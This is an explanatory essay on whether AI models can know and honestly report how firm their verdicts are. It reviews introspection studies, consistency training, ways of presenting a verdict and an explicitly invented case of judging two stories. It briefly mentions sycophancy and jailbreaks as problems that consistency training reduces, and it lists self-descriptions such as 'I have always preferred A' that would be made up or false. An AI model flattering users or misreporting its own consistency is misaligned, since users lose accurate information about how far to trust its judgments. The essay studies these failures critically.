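An assistant that could tell how firm its verdict was could include this in its answer. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people have to infer from a person's behaviour. A model's report shows such access only if it is accurate and also better than what another model could work out from the same evidence.

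Models' reports about their own temperature fail this test. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature setting when simply asked. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a model estimating its temperature from text it has written does only as well as another model reading the same text. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access in 21 open models. The models' statements about grammar and likely next words matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

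Other results are more favourable. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations using information that isn't in their training data. The models struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story, so a verdict that follows several paragraphs of reasoning may also be hard to predict.

The closest test to predicting a verdict comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. Models chose between two actions in difficult ethical dilemmas, ten times each with written reasoning. The models then had to predict, without reasoning, which action they would eventually choose. The researchers compared the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

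$$KL(p \parallel p') = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of action $k$ after reasoning and $p'_k$ is the predicted probability. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction. If a model picks the first action 70% of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 80% gives a divergence of 0.03 and a prediction of 95% gives 0.32.

GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices much more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. Across all the tasks in the study, models also tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them. The advantage was modest on the dilemmas, where self-predictions averaged 68.7% and the ten comparison models averaged 62.5%. The best of those ten, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 70.3%.

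This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B's internals and found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suggest produced a more careful analysis. If so, the model may simply have answered the dilemma better, without using any knowledge of itself. The researchers also obtained each predicted distribution from ten separate runs, whereas a user in one conversation sees only one prediction, which doesn't show the spread.

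Some models seem to have limited access to their own earlier states within a conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted words into a model's reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in particular seemed to check the words against what they had been about to write. An ability like this might help a model recognise that a verdict wasn't its own, but it couldn't show what the model would have answered in a different conversation.

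Models' broader self-descriptions are unreliable too. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' agreement with statements about their preferences predicted their advice in matching situations, using only situations on which people disagreed. It predicted the advice poorly. Until models do better, a model's saying "I feel strongly about this" is not good evidence that it would give the same verdict again.

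### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can try to make verdicts more stable through training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, and respond as it would have without them. The model became less sycophantic. Developers could use the same method to train a model to ignore an author's name or the order of two stories.

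This method trains the model towards its own answer to the plain prompt, so if that answer is bad, training makes it harder to change. Developers also have to decide in advance what is irrelevant. A model that learns to ignore suggestions may also ignore good ones, as the experiments with reliable sources showed.

Training a model to repeat its most common verdict has another risk. Suppose everyone agrees which story is better in each of 100 pairs. The model picks the better story in 80% of runs for 60 of the pairs, and in 40% of runs for the other 40.

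| | Before training | After training to repeat the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two runs disagree | 38% | 0% |
| Correct verdicts in one run | 48 + 16 = 64 | 60 |

The model's verdicts become perfectly consistent but less accurate, because it now gets all 40 of the harder pairs wrong every time. Asking again also no longer helps identify the doubtful verdicts. A more cautious method would train away only the irrelevant influence. For the two stories in the swap-test example, the model could be trained to support A at 55% in both orders, which is A's average support across the two. The verdicts would still vary, but the order would no longer affect them.

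Training might also improve what a model can report about itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on decisions that followed an unstated preference. With enough of this training, the models could describe the preference accurately, although they hadn't been trained to do so. The researchers found that the internal representation of the preference moved to earlier layers of the network, where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could presumably use it. In accurate models, the parts that mattered for making decisions also overlapped more with those that mattered for describing them. Because the researchers had instilled these preferences in a controlled setting, the result doesn't show that a model can describe a taste in fiction that it acquired by accident, or say how often it would act on that taste.

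### Ways of presenting a verdict

An assistant can honestly decline to choose by saying "I'd rather not rank these". Saying "I have no preferences" takes a side in the unsettled dispute over whether models have preferences, and may mislead a user if the model would choose the same option in 97% of runs. Hedging is even less informative, because it can hide a strong lean. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and generally to avoid deliberate vagueness. When a model judges a story, however, it has no dependable way to find out how much confidence is justified.

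In a single conversation, it is usually best for the assistant to state a tentative preference and give reasons for it. If it prefers a story because the ending follows from the opening, the user can check that reason, even if the model would have preferred the other story in another conversation. The reasons may not be what produced the preference, so the assistant should present them as support for the verdict, not as an account of how the model reached it. "Tentative" is also vague, since it could describe a 55% lean or a 95% one.

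Reporting the spread solves that problem, but it has to be measured first. Software around the model could run the question several times in each order, in separate contexts, and report the counts. This would cost many times as much as one answer, which seems worthwhile for judging a competition entry but excessive for choosing a holiday read.

An assistant can sensibly commit to a verdict when the difference between the options is large or when the user just wants a pick. "Start with A" is a recommendation, and it doesn't imply that the assistant would recommend A again tomorrow.

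### An invented case

Suppose a user pastes in two unpublished stories, A and B, in that order, and asks which is better. The assistant chooses A. The user then runs three tests, starting a new conversation for every run. The case and its numbers are invented.

| Test | Order | Runs won by A |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | A first | 9 of 10 |
| Ten paraphrases, one run each | A first | 7 of 10 |
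| Original wording, swapped order | B first | 5 of 10 |

A won 21 of the 30 runs, or 70%, but it had first place in 20 of them. Giving the two orders equal weight, and counting the paraphrases with the other runs in which A came first, the result is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{16}{20} + \frac{5}{10}\right) = 65\%$$

The margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so an even split is still possible. The drop from nine wins to five suggests position bias but doesn't establish it. If order made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up in about 14% of such experiments. The drop from nine to seven under paraphrasing could easily be chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 160 runs in each order.

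What the assistant can truthfully say depends on whether these results are in its prompt:

| Sentence | Without the test results | With the test results |
|---|---|---|
| "I lean towards A, because its ending follows from its opening." | Truthful, if the reason fits the text | Truthful, if the reason fits the text |
| "The order of the stories may have affected my choice." | Truthful as a general caution | Truthful, with some evidence from this pair |
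| "A won 21 of 30 runs, but it came first in 20 of them." | Made up | Truthful |
| "I would choose A again." | Unfounded | Likely with the same prompt, an even chance with B first |
| "A is clearly better." | Too strong for one reading | Too strong, and the counts measure consistency, not quality |
| "I have always preferred A." | Unfounded | False |

The last sentence is false because B won nine of the runs. It also wrongly implies that the assistant has a memory of earlier judgments. The assistant has information about the other runs only if somebody supplies it, and even then it has no more than the user does.

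The claim "I have always preferred story A" isn't true on any account of whose opinion it is. If there are only separate samples, no one exists who could have preferred A. If the speaker is the conversation thread, it began with the conversation. If the opinion is the model's tendency to choose A, 65% of the time isn't "always". The assistant's character could have a lifelong love of story A within a fiction, but the user has asked about two real manuscripts and hasn't agreed to a fiction. Even if A had won all 30 runs, the accurate statement would be "A won every test", which the user can check.
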